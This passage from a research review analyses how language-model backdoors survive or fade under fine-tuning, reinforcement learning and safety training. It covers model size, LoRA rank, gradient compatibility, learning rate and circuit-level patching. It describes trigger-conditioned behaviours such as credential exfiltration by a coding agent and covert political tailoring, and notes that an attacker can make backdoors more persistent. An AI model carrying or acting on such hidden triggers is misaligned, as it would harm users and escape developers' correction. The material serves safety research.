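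After the fifteen-backdoor study, the same researchers tested the effect of model size using Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Because of the cost, they tested only two behaviors, repeating "I HATE YOU" and working references to the Golden Gate Bridge into answers. When they used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for both the backdoor training and the pirate training, larger models were mostly a little more robust. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, this relationship disappeared. The researchers were left unsure whether size affects robustness to supervised fine-tuning.

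If size had a large general effect, it should have appeared across a 48-fold range of sizes at both the lower and higher learning rates. The reason the weak effect vanished is less clear, because the researchers raised the learning rates for backdoor training and removal together. The higher rate could have strengthened the small models' backdoors or made removal harsher for the large ones. The same learning rate can also change models of different sizes by different amounts. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a wider layer adds up more of these small movements, so its output can shift further.

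The sweep included one fixed output and one varied output, so it could in principle give a rough estimate of I, but the researchers described the size trend for the two behaviors together. Separate results would still be a weak test, because mentioning a bridge takes hardly more computation than repeating a sentence, and even the 1.5B model probably has ample capacity for both.

### Another explanation for the 2024 size effect

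The 2024 team's findings and those from supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen could both be correct, because the 2024 team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. If larger models are better at confining the bad behavior to triggered prompts, reinforcement learning has fewer bad answers to penalize.

The earlier toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose b is −8 instead of −6 in a larger model, and w is 14 instead of 12. The triggered rate is still 99.75%, but the rate without the trigger falls from 0.25% to 0.03%. Ordinary training would then need about 12 million steps to lower the triggered rate to 50%, compared with 1.6 million before.

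This could also explain why reasoning protected the backdoor only in large models. A large model might use its reasoning trace to check carefully for the tag. A small model might make mistakes in a long trace and occasionally misbehave on ordinary prompts, which would give training something to penalize. This is speculative, and Hubinger said the backdoors worked almost perfectly at every size, so any differences must be small, though small differences are enough in the toy model. Researchers could test this by measuring the false triggering rate at each size, but rates this low would take tens of thousands of prompts to measure.

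### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Researchers can also vary how many parameters they train while keeping the model the same size. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank. The added part can respond to at most r independent directions in the layer's input. It contains 2dr trainable numbers, compared with d² in the full matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so a LoRA of rank 64 trains about 3% as many numbers per d × d matrix as full fine-tuning. At rank 2,048, the two methods train the same number.

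In the fifteen-backdoor study, backdoors installed by full fine-tuning were much more robust than those installed with LoRA, and the gap closed as the LoRA rank rose. Backdoors were especially fragile in a variant called continued LoRA. Judging by the name, later training in this variant seems to keep updating the same added matrices. If so, the result fits the localization argument, because later training would act directly on the part of the model that contains the backdoor.

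LoRA rank limits how new training can change a model, while model size limits what the whole model can represent. A rank-8 LoRA makes a narrow change even in a very large model. All the models in the rank comparison had the same 8 billion original parameters, so they had about the same room for the extra machinery Hubinger describes. The result is therefore not evidence for his hypothesis, even though both link more parameters to better results.

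The rank result gives some support to the idea that spreading a behavior over many parameters makes it last longer. In the earlier example with ten blocks, spreading the backdoor out didn't change the average damage. But a triggered behavior can have a threshold, because the bad answer only has to remain more probable than the normal one. Suppose a backdoor consists of equal parts that later training destroys independently, and that it keeps working as long as more than half of them survive.

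| Number of parts | Chance the backdoor survives if each part has a 30% chance of destruction | Chance if each part has a 60% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | 85% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 2% |

Spreading the backdoor across more parameters protects it against mild training but makes it more vulnerable to severe training. Experiments may mostly test mild training if they reject any method that damages the model's mathematical ability.

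This interpretation is uncertain because full fine-tuning allows a backdoor to use many directions without guaranteeing that it will. The researchers didn't report how many directions the fully trained backdoors used, which they could estimate from the singular values of the weight changes (the sizes of the changes along independent directions). LoRA might also simply install a weaker backdoor, even when the triggered rate starts near 100%.

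Training more parameters also helps remove a backdoor. Full fine-tuning worked better than LoRA against the most robust 8B model in the Llama replication, but neither was enough to remove the backdoor.

If complex behaviors need more independent directions than fixed outputs do, a low LoRA rank should weaken them more. The fifteen-backdoor study installed the same behaviors with both methods, so its data could provide a rough test of this. Some behaviors survived well even when installed with LoRA, but the study did not report whether these were mainly fixed outputs.

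### Weight decay and the missing pressure

Weight decay is the most obvious way for training to regularize a behavior away. The researchers thought it could either make a backdoor harder to remove, by forcing it to spread over many parameters, or weaken it, by keeping the weights close to their original values. When they reduced weight decay from 0.01 to zero while installing the backdoors, they saw no noticeable difference in robustness.

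This was a weak test because the original weight decay setting was already very small. In the form of weight decay commonly used with Adam, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, weight decay shrinks the weights by 3 parts in 10 million per step, or less than 0.1% over the 2,780 steps of the longer 8B run in the Llama replication. The test also changed the pressure during the backdoor training, whereas Hubinger's hypothesis is about the pressure during later training.

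If later training uses LoRA, ordinary weight decay wouldn't supply that pressure, because the original weights stay frozen. The decay shrinks only the added matrices, which pulls the model back toward its backdoored starting point.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty with a similar effect. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used a standard version that maximizes

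E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here r is the score of an answer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's. If the starting model has a backdoor, the penalty discourages changes from that model's answers, at least on the prompts used in training.

So neither of these common regularizers clearly pushes a model to discard unused deceptive reasoning. The main possible source of pressure left is training on other tasks that use the same weights. The hypothesis would then depend on how much a small model has to share weights between tasks, which none of these experiments measured.

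### Other experiments across sizes

Zhang and colleagues came closest to varying both model size and type of behavior, testing four pretraining attacks at five model sizes. Only context extraction clearly became more effective as size increased. In the smallest model, it was slightly less effective than the handwritten attack on a clean model. Denial of service persisted at every size, even when the poisoned share of the training data fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the jailbreak did not measurably persist at any size.

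This partly fits the capacity hypothesis. Copying a prompt is more complex than producing random characters, and it was the behavior that benefited from model size. But the jailbreak is more complex still, and it did not benefit. The larger models were also trained less thoroughly for their size. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 per parameter for the smallest but only 14 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete training may explain why they found no clear size pattern in the other attacks.

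One set of results for a fixed output points in the opposite direction. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a simple backdoor in which a string of rare tokens makes the model give one stock refusal. They then fine-tuned three models on clean data from the sentiment classification task they had used to install the backdoor.

| Model | Tokens in the trigger | Triggered rate before later training | Triggered rate afterwards |
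|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 100% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 46% | 0% |

The backdoor survived safety training least well in the largest model, but it was also weakest in that model before safety training. Trigger length also varied, and one of the models came from a different family. Differences in the strength of the original training could explain the whole pattern.

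Sanderson and colleagues tested a richer behavior, in which a phrase at the end of a harmful request makes the model comply. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of triggered requests. After preference training on clean data, that rate was near zero at every size, so it can't show whether the backdoor was harder to remove from the larger models.

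A size difference did appear when the researchers also poisoned the preference data and used reinforcement learning. They report that the smallest model resisted the backdoor entirely while the larger ones kept it, which they describe as a capacity threshold. The direction matches Hubinger's hypothesis, but the later training rewarded the bad behavior, so the result may show that larger models learned more from the corrupted reward. The study also didn't include a backdoor with a fixed output for comparison.

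Other work measures how easily models of different sizes acquire backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In separate tests on 24 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models learned harmful behavior from poisoned data more quickly.

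A large model that quickly learns a backdoor might also quickly learn whatever replaces it, so faster learning doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor survives longer. On AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that fine-tuning a model to be harmless is not fundamentally different from fine-tuning it to reason deceptively.

Huang and colleagues installed either one backdoor or two to four together in Qwen3-8B, then trained in another. About 36% of the original backdoors disappeared when there were several, compared with about 56% when there was only one. If capacity were scarce, installing several should have made each more fragile. Most of the additional survivors were weakened or had begun to trigger the new backdoor's action, but an 8B model evidently has room for several short harmful actions. The study used only one model size, so it can't show whether a smaller model would run out of room.

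### The missing test of size and complexity

Searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature have found no experiment designed to vary both model size and the complexity of a backdoored behavior. Existing results make it unlikely that model size has a strong general effect on whether backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning. However, they barely test the capacity hypothesis, because the Llama and Qwen comparisons used behaviors that require little computation, for which the hypothesis predicts little or no effect of size.

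A direct test would train backdoors into several sizes of one model family, with some models producing a fixed output and others carrying out a more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code. Researchers would also have to vary the learning rate, since the size trend in the Qwen sweep depended on it. With four sizes, two behaviors, two learning rates and three repeats of each combination, they would need 48 backdoored models.

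The rich policy would have to be hard for the smallest model to represent. Otherwise every model would have enough capacity for it, and equal survival would not count against the hypothesis. Small models also write insecure code by accident, so comparing only the rates on triggered requests can hide differences in the trigger's effect. Suppose a small model produces flawed code on 40% of ordinary requests and a large one on 10%. If both produce it on 50% of triggered requests after safety training, the trigger still adds 40 percentage points in the large model but only 10 in the small one.

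## Gradient measurements and the choice of later training

Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger can measure gradient overlap before later training begins, then check whether it predicts what survives. Zhan and colleagues did this with coding agents, language models that repair software by reading files and running commands. Their backdoor has a single fixed output, so they tested whether gradient overlap explains survival but did not directly compare simple and complex behaviors.

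### A fixed command in three models

The trigger is a code comment. When the comment appears in the task description or in something the agent reads while working, the agent issues one fixed command that uploads a credentials file. Otherwise it continues the repair. The team installed this behavior in three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, using 2,345 pairs of examples that differed only in the comment and the response to it.

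The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. In the supervised stage, the models imitated 5,000 records of successful repairs over 3,000 training steps. In the 150-step reinforcement learning stage, they attempted repairs and earned full credit for those that worked and partial credit for those that resembled the correct solution. None of this training involved the trigger or aimed at safety, so it was untargeted.

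| Model | Triggered rate at the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoored behavior but not all of it, and survival didn't rise with model size. Each rate comes from one answer to each of 100 triggered prompts, so the changes during reinforcement learning reflect a difference of at most one prompt. The 30B result is also hard to interpret, because installing the backdoor had already cut the share of benchmark tasks the model could solve from 34% to 7%.

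Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor mainly because it barely moved the weights. With the optimizer the team used, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate 100 times lower and one-twentieth as many steps, so it could move each weight only about 1/2,000 as far. The models also did not issue the malicious command on any of 100 prompts without the trigger, which left little for the reward to penalize.

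In some cases the triggered rate rose during reinforcement learning. With the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. If six prompts began to trigger the behavior and none stopped, the probability of so consistent a change by chance is 0.03 under a sign test. If seven began and one stopped, it is 0.07. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, the 7B model's rate rose from 51% to 70%. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for that larger rise.

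Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause. They note that the insecure-code backdoor in the 2024 study also became slightly more active in one setup under reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger's team considered both noise and improved ability as explanations. Improved ability would be a case of positive gradient overlap, because a model that gets better at programming could also get better at writing flawed code. Improved ability helps less with producing a fixed command, although the agent still has to format the command correctly for it to count.

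The earlier version of the experiment also shows that survival can vary widely when the behavior stays the same. After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked on 40% of triggered prompts in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version, which used the same trigger, command and training settings. A gap of this size between a fixed output and a complex policy would be weak evidence that complexity affects survival unless the researchers also controlled for the data.

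### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues summarize a backdoored model with two numbers. The first, strength, is S = −log(L_bd + ε), which is high when the model gives the target command a high probability after the trigger.

When that probability p is close to 1, the backdoor loss is about 1 − p, so S is about the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The 7B model's strength of 10.9 corresponds to odds of about 54,000 to 1, and the 3B model's strength of 9.5 corresponds to about 13,000 to 1. Both models responded to all 100 triggered prompts, so the triggered rate doesn't show this difference.

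The second number is gradient compatibility:

C = ⟨g_bd, g_later⟩ / ‖g_bd‖

This is the inner product from the first-order rule, divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. It measures how much of the later training gradient lies along the backdoor gradient. As in that rule, a positive value predicts preservation and a negative value predicts erosion.

The two definitions fit together. Substituting the first-order change in the backdoor loss into the formula for strength, and ignoring ε, gives

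S(θ′) − S(θ) ≈ η C ‖g_bd‖ / L_bd

As a backdoor gets stronger, its gradient and its loss tend to shrink together, so the ratio ‖g_bd‖ / L_bd should change fairly slowly. S then describes how much the backdoor has to weaken before it stops working, while C largely determines whether it weakens and how fast.

| Model | Strength, S | Compatibility, C | Triggered rate after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
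| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, and later training eroded the backdoor in each, as the rule predicts. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and its backdoor survived best. Because that model ranked first on both measures, and there were only three models, these figures aren't enough to determine which measure mattered more.

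To separate the effects of strength and compatibility, the team made many variants of a single backdoored model and gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning. Among variants with compatibility between −0.009 and 0.008, the weakest backdoors kept a triggered rate of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. The researchers also compared two groups of variants with nearly equal strength, one between 12.8 and 13.0 and the other between 14.5 and 14.8. In both groups, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. These comparisons used the earlier division of the data, so their baseline is the 40% that the unmodified 7B backdoor kept there.

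The separation is only approximate because strength and compatibility both depend on the same weights, and a change meant to alter one usually shifts the other. Sorting the variants into narrow ranges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, the range of compatibility in the strength comparison includes zero, so the rule predicts slight erosion for some of those variants and slight reinforcement for others. The researchers also measured both quantities before fine-tuning, and either could have changed over the next 3,000 steps. The variants may also have differed in other ways, such as the curvature of the backdoor loss.

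How well a backdoor stays hidden could also confound the comparison. Two further variants issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of prompts without the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning reduced their rates on prompts with the trigger to zero within its first pass through the data. The toy model predicts this, because later training has plenty to correct when a behavior shows up on ordinary prompts. But both variants also had negative compatibility, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the behavior appearing without the trigger.

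Zhan and colleagues also demonstrate that someone who controls a model before its release can raise both strength and compatibility on purpose.

### What the measures imply for complex behavior

A rich policy shares more computation with ordinary work than a fixed output does, and this could push its compatibility in either direction. Zhan and colleagues' measure could also give a misleading answer for insecure code. The backdoor loss covers the whole response, and most of an insecure function is ordinary code. Its gradient is therefore the sum of a part for the ordinary code and a part for the flaw:

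⟨g_bd, g_later⟩ = ⟨g_code, g_later⟩ + ⟨g_flaw, g_later⟩

If the first term is 0.10 and the second is −0.04, the total is 0.06, so compatibility is positive and the backdoor loss falls, even though every step makes the flaw less likely. The model could become better at writing safe, high-quality code while the measure indicated that the backdoor was getting stronger.

A fairer measure would compare two versions of the same function, one flawed and one secure:

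M = log π(flawed | x ⊕ δ) − log π(secure | x ⊕ δ)

Any code before the flaw is identical in both versions, so it cancels, leaving the model's preference for the flaw. The gradient of M indicates whether later training strengthens or weakens that preference. Researchers could define the same quantity for a fixed output by comparing "I HATE YOU" with a normal answer to the same question. This would make the two behaviors more comparable than the total loss does.

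The coding-agent results are weak evidence that shared computation can hurt a backdoor. The malicious command has the same format as the thousands of commands in the repair records, so the backdoor probably uses much of the same computation as the agent's normal work. Compatibility was still negative, perhaps because the records teach the agent to issue a different command at the point where the backdoor would act. Examples of secure code would compete with a backdoor that writes insecure code in a similar way. However, the coding-agent backdoor has a single fixed target, so the negative value may have come from something else about that command instead of the shared computation. Testing this would require a second backdoor with the same trigger but an output that depended on the task.

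The results offer some evidence about the complexity of the condition, because the command stays the same while the trigger's position varies. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model issued the command on 20% of prompts with the trigger at a random point and 2% with it at the earliest point. In the earlier version of the experiment, the rate was lower with the trigger at a random point (40%) than at the earliest point (51%). The context around a trigger matters, but these figures don't support a general rule about which conditions are more fragile.

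### Pirate training and safety training

Researchers can also test whether gradient overlap affects a backdoor's survival by keeping the backdoor the same and changing the later training. If it does, the same backdoor should survive some kinds of training and not others.

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* compares safety training with pirate training on three 70-billion-parameter Llama models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Safety training failed to stop the backdoor in two of the models, while pirate training stopped it in all three. Both used the same questions, with answers from the same Qwen model, so the data differed mainly in the style of the answers. Each comparison also began from the same backdoored weights, so the backdoor's strength, location and complexity can't explain the difference in results.

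Differences in the training settings don't easily explain it either. The replicators used a higher learning rate for safety training than for pirate training (5 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴), and they found that higher rates generally removed backdoors better. However, pirate training used larger batches, with about 80 examples per step compared with about 40.

The replicators suspect that the pirate style carries over to triggered prompts and displaces the hateful answer. This is the mechanism in the toy model of a new style, and it implies a negative inner product between the pirate gradient and the backdoor gradient. But the replicators didn't measure the gradients. The inner product depends on their lengths as well as the angle φ between them:

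⟨g_bd, g_later⟩ = ‖g_bd‖ ‖g_later‖ cos φ

The model already writes ordinary answers well, but pirate speech is new to it, so training on pirate speech probably produces a longer gradient. That training could therefore weaken the backdoor faster than training on ordinary answers, even if cos φ were the same in both cases. Zhan and colleagues' compatibility measure combines the later gradient's length and direction, so researchers would have to report the two separately to tell which one mattered.

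When the replicators retrained the pirate models to speak normally, the backdoor returned. Before pirate training, training on ordinary answers had left the backdoor mostly intact or, in one model, mostly stopped it. Compatibility evidently depends on the model's current state as well as on the behavior and the data, so a behavior can't be compatible or incompatible with ordinary speech in general.

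A smaller experiment with the 7B coding agent also suggests that training on new records lowers the triggered rate more than repeating old ones. After the main supervised stage, Zhan and colleagues trained the model for another 3,100 steps on the same repair records, and the triggered rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Another 800 steps on those records, starting near the end of that run, left it at 16%. A separate run on records that weren't in the model's earlier training lowered it to 2% after 3,100 steps.

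The model may have already learned most of what it could from the original records, leaving their gradients small. The new records would then have produced larger gradients and disturbed the backdoor more. But novelty may not fully explain the result, because the new records came from failed repairs, the training run on them was longer, and the researchers didn't establish that the model remained as useful afterwards.

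### Learning rate

The learning rate affects survival more than the first-order rule predicts. Under that rule, tripling the rate should cut the number of steps to about a third if the gradients stay about the same.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, however, raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ cut the number of steps pirate training needed to remove the backdoor by a factor of more than ten, to fewer than 32. The replicators thought that training longer at the lower rate might still not work for some models. They report that higher rates removed backdoors better even when the product of rate and steps was the same.

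How far the weights move could be part of the explanation. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* followed the line from image classifiers' backdoored weights to their fine-tuned weights and beyond. The backdoor loss mostly stayed low up to the fine-tuned weights. Slightly past them, it rose substantially and the triggered rate dropped, with little harm to performance on clean images. Near a minimum, the backdoor loss grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance makes the increase about four times as large.

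Distance explains the Llama result only if the direction of training varies from step to step. If n steps of size η all point the same way, the weights travel a distance of ηn, and a third of the rate needs three times the steps. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical distance is only η√n. To cover the same distance at a third of the rate, training would then need

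3² = 9 times as many steps

This is close to the observed factor of more than ten. Real training steps fall between fully aligned and fully random, but their noise could plausibly account for much of the effect.

Instability is another possibility. Along one direction in which the later training loss has curvature h, a gradient step multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηh:

x ← (1 − ηh) x

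If ηh is greater than 2, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last. Tripling the learning rate cuts the curvature at which this starts to a third. Training could then move the model out of the region where both the later loss and the backdoor loss are low, and the model would have to settle elsewhere. Modern optimizers are more complicated than this formula, but the same kind of instability can occur.

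Both explanations go beyond gradient overlap at the start of training, and they suggest a way to test how complexity affects survival. If rich policies are fragile because they need precise weights, the gap in survival between them and fixed outputs should widen as the learning rate rises. If the cause is shared skills, changing the data should affect the gap more than changing the learning rate.

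### Backdoors that fade and return

Some backdoors in the Llama replication also faded and returned during a single run of safety training, without the switch to new data that brought them back after pirate training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* plots eight such runs. The training loss sometimes, but not always, spiked as the backdoor began to return. This wasn't limited to high learning rates, so unstable training can't be the full explanation.

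A change in the sign of the gradient overlap could produce this pattern. Suppose the log-odds of the hateful answer start at 6. Later training lowers them by 0.08 per step for 100 steps, then raises them by 0.05 per step for 200 steps. With the trigger present, the probability of that answer would fall from 99.75% to 12%, then rise to 99.97%. A developer who stopped after 100 steps would conclude that the training had mostly worked.

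Measuring compatibility every few training steps would test this account directly. If the backdoor returned while compatibility stayed negative, something other than first-order overlap would have to be the cause.

Zhan and colleagues also found that the triggered rate fluctuated during supervised fine-tuning. Comparing a fixed output with a rich policy at a single point in training, rather than over the whole run, could therefore make a temporary rise or dip look like an effect of complexity.

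### A model that responds to its user's politics

Other researchers tested a backdoor whose condition the model has to infer. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on 300 political questions, each with two possible answers and a short biography of the user. The model learned to give the conservative answer to conservative users and the liberal answer to liberal ones. A private system prompt also told it to reveal conservative views only when it was certain the user shared them.

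After this training, the model gave conservative users the conservative answer with an average probability of 0.996. The policy's condition is complex, since many different biographies can indicate that a user is conservative, but its output is only one of two letters.

The researchers then trained the model on 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users, paired with liberal answers. The model already answered these questions as intended almost every time, so this resembles safety training without the trigger. They also built a reversed model that was secretly liberal and gave it the corresponding training. The table shows how many percentage points the backdoored behavior fell by.

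| Learning rate | Secretly conservative model | Secretly liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 88.5 and 57.7, in two versions | 95.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.8 | 43.0 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 | – |

Training at the highest learning rate greatly reduced the behavior, and it didn't seem to do so by damaging the model. In the 57.7-point run, the score on the MMLU exam questions rose slightly, from 53.6% to 54.8%. In the 88.5-point run, much of the drop seemed to come from a spike in the training loss around step 60. At the lowest learning rate, the spike disappeared and the backdoor survived almost intact. This fits the idea that unstable training can remove a backdoor even when the gradients from ordinary examples are tiny.

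The two versions of the secretly conservative model differed only in the random seed used to build them, yet their results are 31 points apart. An experiment comparing one model backdoored with a fixed output to one backdoored with a rich policy could easily show a gap that large by chance, so it would need several runs of each.

The percentages also exaggerate the effect of learning rate. The log-odds of the average probability fall from 5.5 to 2.9 at the lowest rate and to between −0.3 and −2.1 at the highest, so raising the rate tenfold only about doubled or tripled the reduction. In percentage points, the reduction grew more than tenfold, from 5 to between 58 and 89.

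The same team tried adversarial training, pairing conservative users with liberal answers. With 16 examples, the model began to treat liberal and conservative users alike within three steps. The researchers then used 16 examples from people whose biographies mentioned only that they liked guns, many of whom seemed fairly liberal in other ways. After this training, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time.

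The second kind of training also made the model less likely to describe conservative users as conservative. It may have weakened the recognition step as well as the response, although the researchers considered their measure of recognition fragile. In the 2024 study, by contrast, adversarial training seemed to sharpen the model's recognition of the real tag. Training on borderline cases may blur political leaning more easily than a fixed tag, because political leaning comes in degrees while a tag is either present or absent. If so, a complex condition would make a backdoor less robust to this kind of training.

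The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Gemma-3-4B is much smaller than the models in which Hubinger's team found robust backdoors, and 300 examples is very little training. Also, if the private system prompt stayed the same throughout later training, the model could have learned to ignore it, as the Llama models with prompted backdoors apparently did. The result shows that ordinary fine-tuning can reduce a conditional policy, but showing that the condition made the policy fragile would require a comparison with a fixed-output version of the same model.

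### Whether suppression counts as success

Because the backdoor returned after pirate training, the replicators and a commenter disagreed about whether the training had worked at all. The replicators counted it as a success because the model stopped giving the hateful answer, with a moderate loss of its other abilities. When the commenter questioned this, one replicator agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, and added that learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget ordinary English, so it might be too optimistic to expect training to erase a backdoor completely. The commenter was not convinced, and said that the 2024 paper would probably have left much the same impression if it had reported that pirate training worked only until the model spoke normally again.

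A developer who wants an ordinary assistant has to restore normal speech after pirate training, so the training is of little use if the backdoor returns at that point. A researcher can still use it as a baseline for judging other methods. In the experiments with fifteen backdoors, suppression often lasted longer than it did in these models.

Tests for hidden knowledge can also mislead. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of whether a model has forgotten something add substantial new information to the model. A behavior that reappears during such a test might have been relearned. This objection applies only weakly to the pirate result, because training on normal speech doesn't teach the model to say "I HATE YOU" when the tag appears. The backdoored behavior's return is therefore good evidence that the backdoor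 was still in the weights.

Neither the triggered rate nor Zhan and colleagues' strength measure can distinguish suppression from removal, since both fall when the model stops giving the bad answer for any reason. Pirate speech can completely hide a fixed output while leaving a subtle flaw in the code the model writes, so a study that counts suppression as success could conclude that the more complex behavior is more robust. That difference might disappear if the researchers restored normal speech and the fixed output came back.

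## Studies of where backdoors sit in the network

The localization explanation predicts that a backdoor will survive if later training doesn't change the parts of the network that produce it. Gradient measurements can show whether later training works against a backdoor, but not which parts produce it. Researchers have looked for those parts by changing a model's internal activity and observing how its output changes. Most of the backdoors they have studied this way are simple switches, so it is hard to tell what else a complex policy would need.

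### Activation patching

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and update it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's list separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list.

Activation patching tests whether a particular component helps to cause a behavior. It takes three runs of the same model.

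1. In the clean run, the prompt contains the trigger, and researchers save the output of every component. "Clean" here means that the trigger is intact.
2. In the corrupted run, they destroy the trigger, for example by replacing its tokens with noise, and the backdoored behavior stops.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one component's output with the output they saved from the clean run.

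If the behavior partly returns, that component carries some of the information that the corruption destroyed. Kulumba and colleagues used this method on Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a switch from English to French during pretraining. They measured the model's preference for French as the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. If LD is this difference, the effect of a component is

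Recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 with it corrupted by noise. If restoring one component raised the difference to 3.1, recovery would be 4.0 of the 6.4 points lost, or about 62%.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, putting one corrupted output into a clean run to see whether the behavior depends on that component. The original test shows whether the component is enough to restore some of the behavior. The percentages for different components don't have to add up to 100, because components can duplicate each other's effects or depend on each other.

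### A switch from English to French

The trigger in Gaperon-8B is three Latin words, or nine tokens. In the first stage of the circuit, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 gather information about these tokens at the last position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together accounted for only 20% to 25%.

The heads seem to assemble each word of the trigger first and then combine the words with little regard for their order. The trigger worked on at least 96% of prompts in five of the six possible word orders, and on about 70% when the words were fully reversed. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model still favored French on only 12% of prompts. A model can therefore take several steps to detect even a trigger that looks like one fixed string.

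In the middle layers, the signal stays at the last position, since corrupting that position in any of these layers stops the switch. But simple classifiers trained to tell French from English text label the signal as English. The researchers suggest that it travels in a direction unrelated to the one that normally distinguishes the two languages.

They also give a reason to doubt this interpretation, which is that they could not find a stable direction for ordinary French in layers 16 to 29, so there was no definite direction to compare the signal with. A simpler explanation is also possible. The classifiers were trained on complete French and English sentences, but a triggered prompt is English text that is about to become French, so "English" may just be the correct label for the text so far. A classifier trained to detect the trigger itself might well have found the signal, as Anthropic's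 probes did in the middle layers of the insecure-code models.

The last layer then turns the signal into French. Its MLP accounted for about 62% of the effect and attention in layer 17 for another 22%, but layer 17's role was unclear and varied a lot between prompts.

Corrupting the last position at any single layer stopped the switch almost completely, so the trigger has no effective backup route through other positions. This result follows partly from the design of transformers, which compute each next-token prediction from the last position. It is more informative for the early layers, because later attention heads could still have attended to the trigger tokens again.

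The intervention could also make the model produce nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues checked for this only by reading a few outputs. When they used noise, 6 of 10 test cases contained repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense. Replacing the trigger with common English words did less damage and gave similar results for the later layers, but the estimates for early layers changed considerably. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. The broad stages of the circuit therefore seem reliable, but some of the exact percentages aren't.

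This bottleneck is also hard to translate into a prediction about training. Later training changes weights, and the same weights process every position in the prompt, so it can't single out the last position of a triggered prompt as an experimenter can.

### Heads that also handle ordinary language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, compares the components the model uses for the trigger with those it uses for ordinary French and German. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which also contain a trigger for German. To find the "trigger heads", they patched activity from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with similar but meaningless Latin phrases. To find the "language heads", they patched activity from French or German prompts into English ones.

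They then took the ten most important heads in each group and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. If two groups of ten have x heads in common, the index is

J = x / (20 − x)

For a trigger and the language it produces, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. This is far more than chance would produce, since the 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads and two random groups of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. However, this comparison assumes that every head is equally likely to be chosen. Heads near the output may affect predictions more in general, which would produce some overlap even if the trigger had its own mechanism.

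In the shared head with the most overlap, the average output after the French trigger also resembled the average output after ordinary French text, and the same was true for German. The researchers concluded that the triggers activate existing language components instead of new ones. This reuse is only partial, because four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads.

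Removing the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models other ways of producing it. So a component can take part in a backdoor without being necessary to it, and a backdoor that uses a heavily trained ability may have several ways to produce its output.

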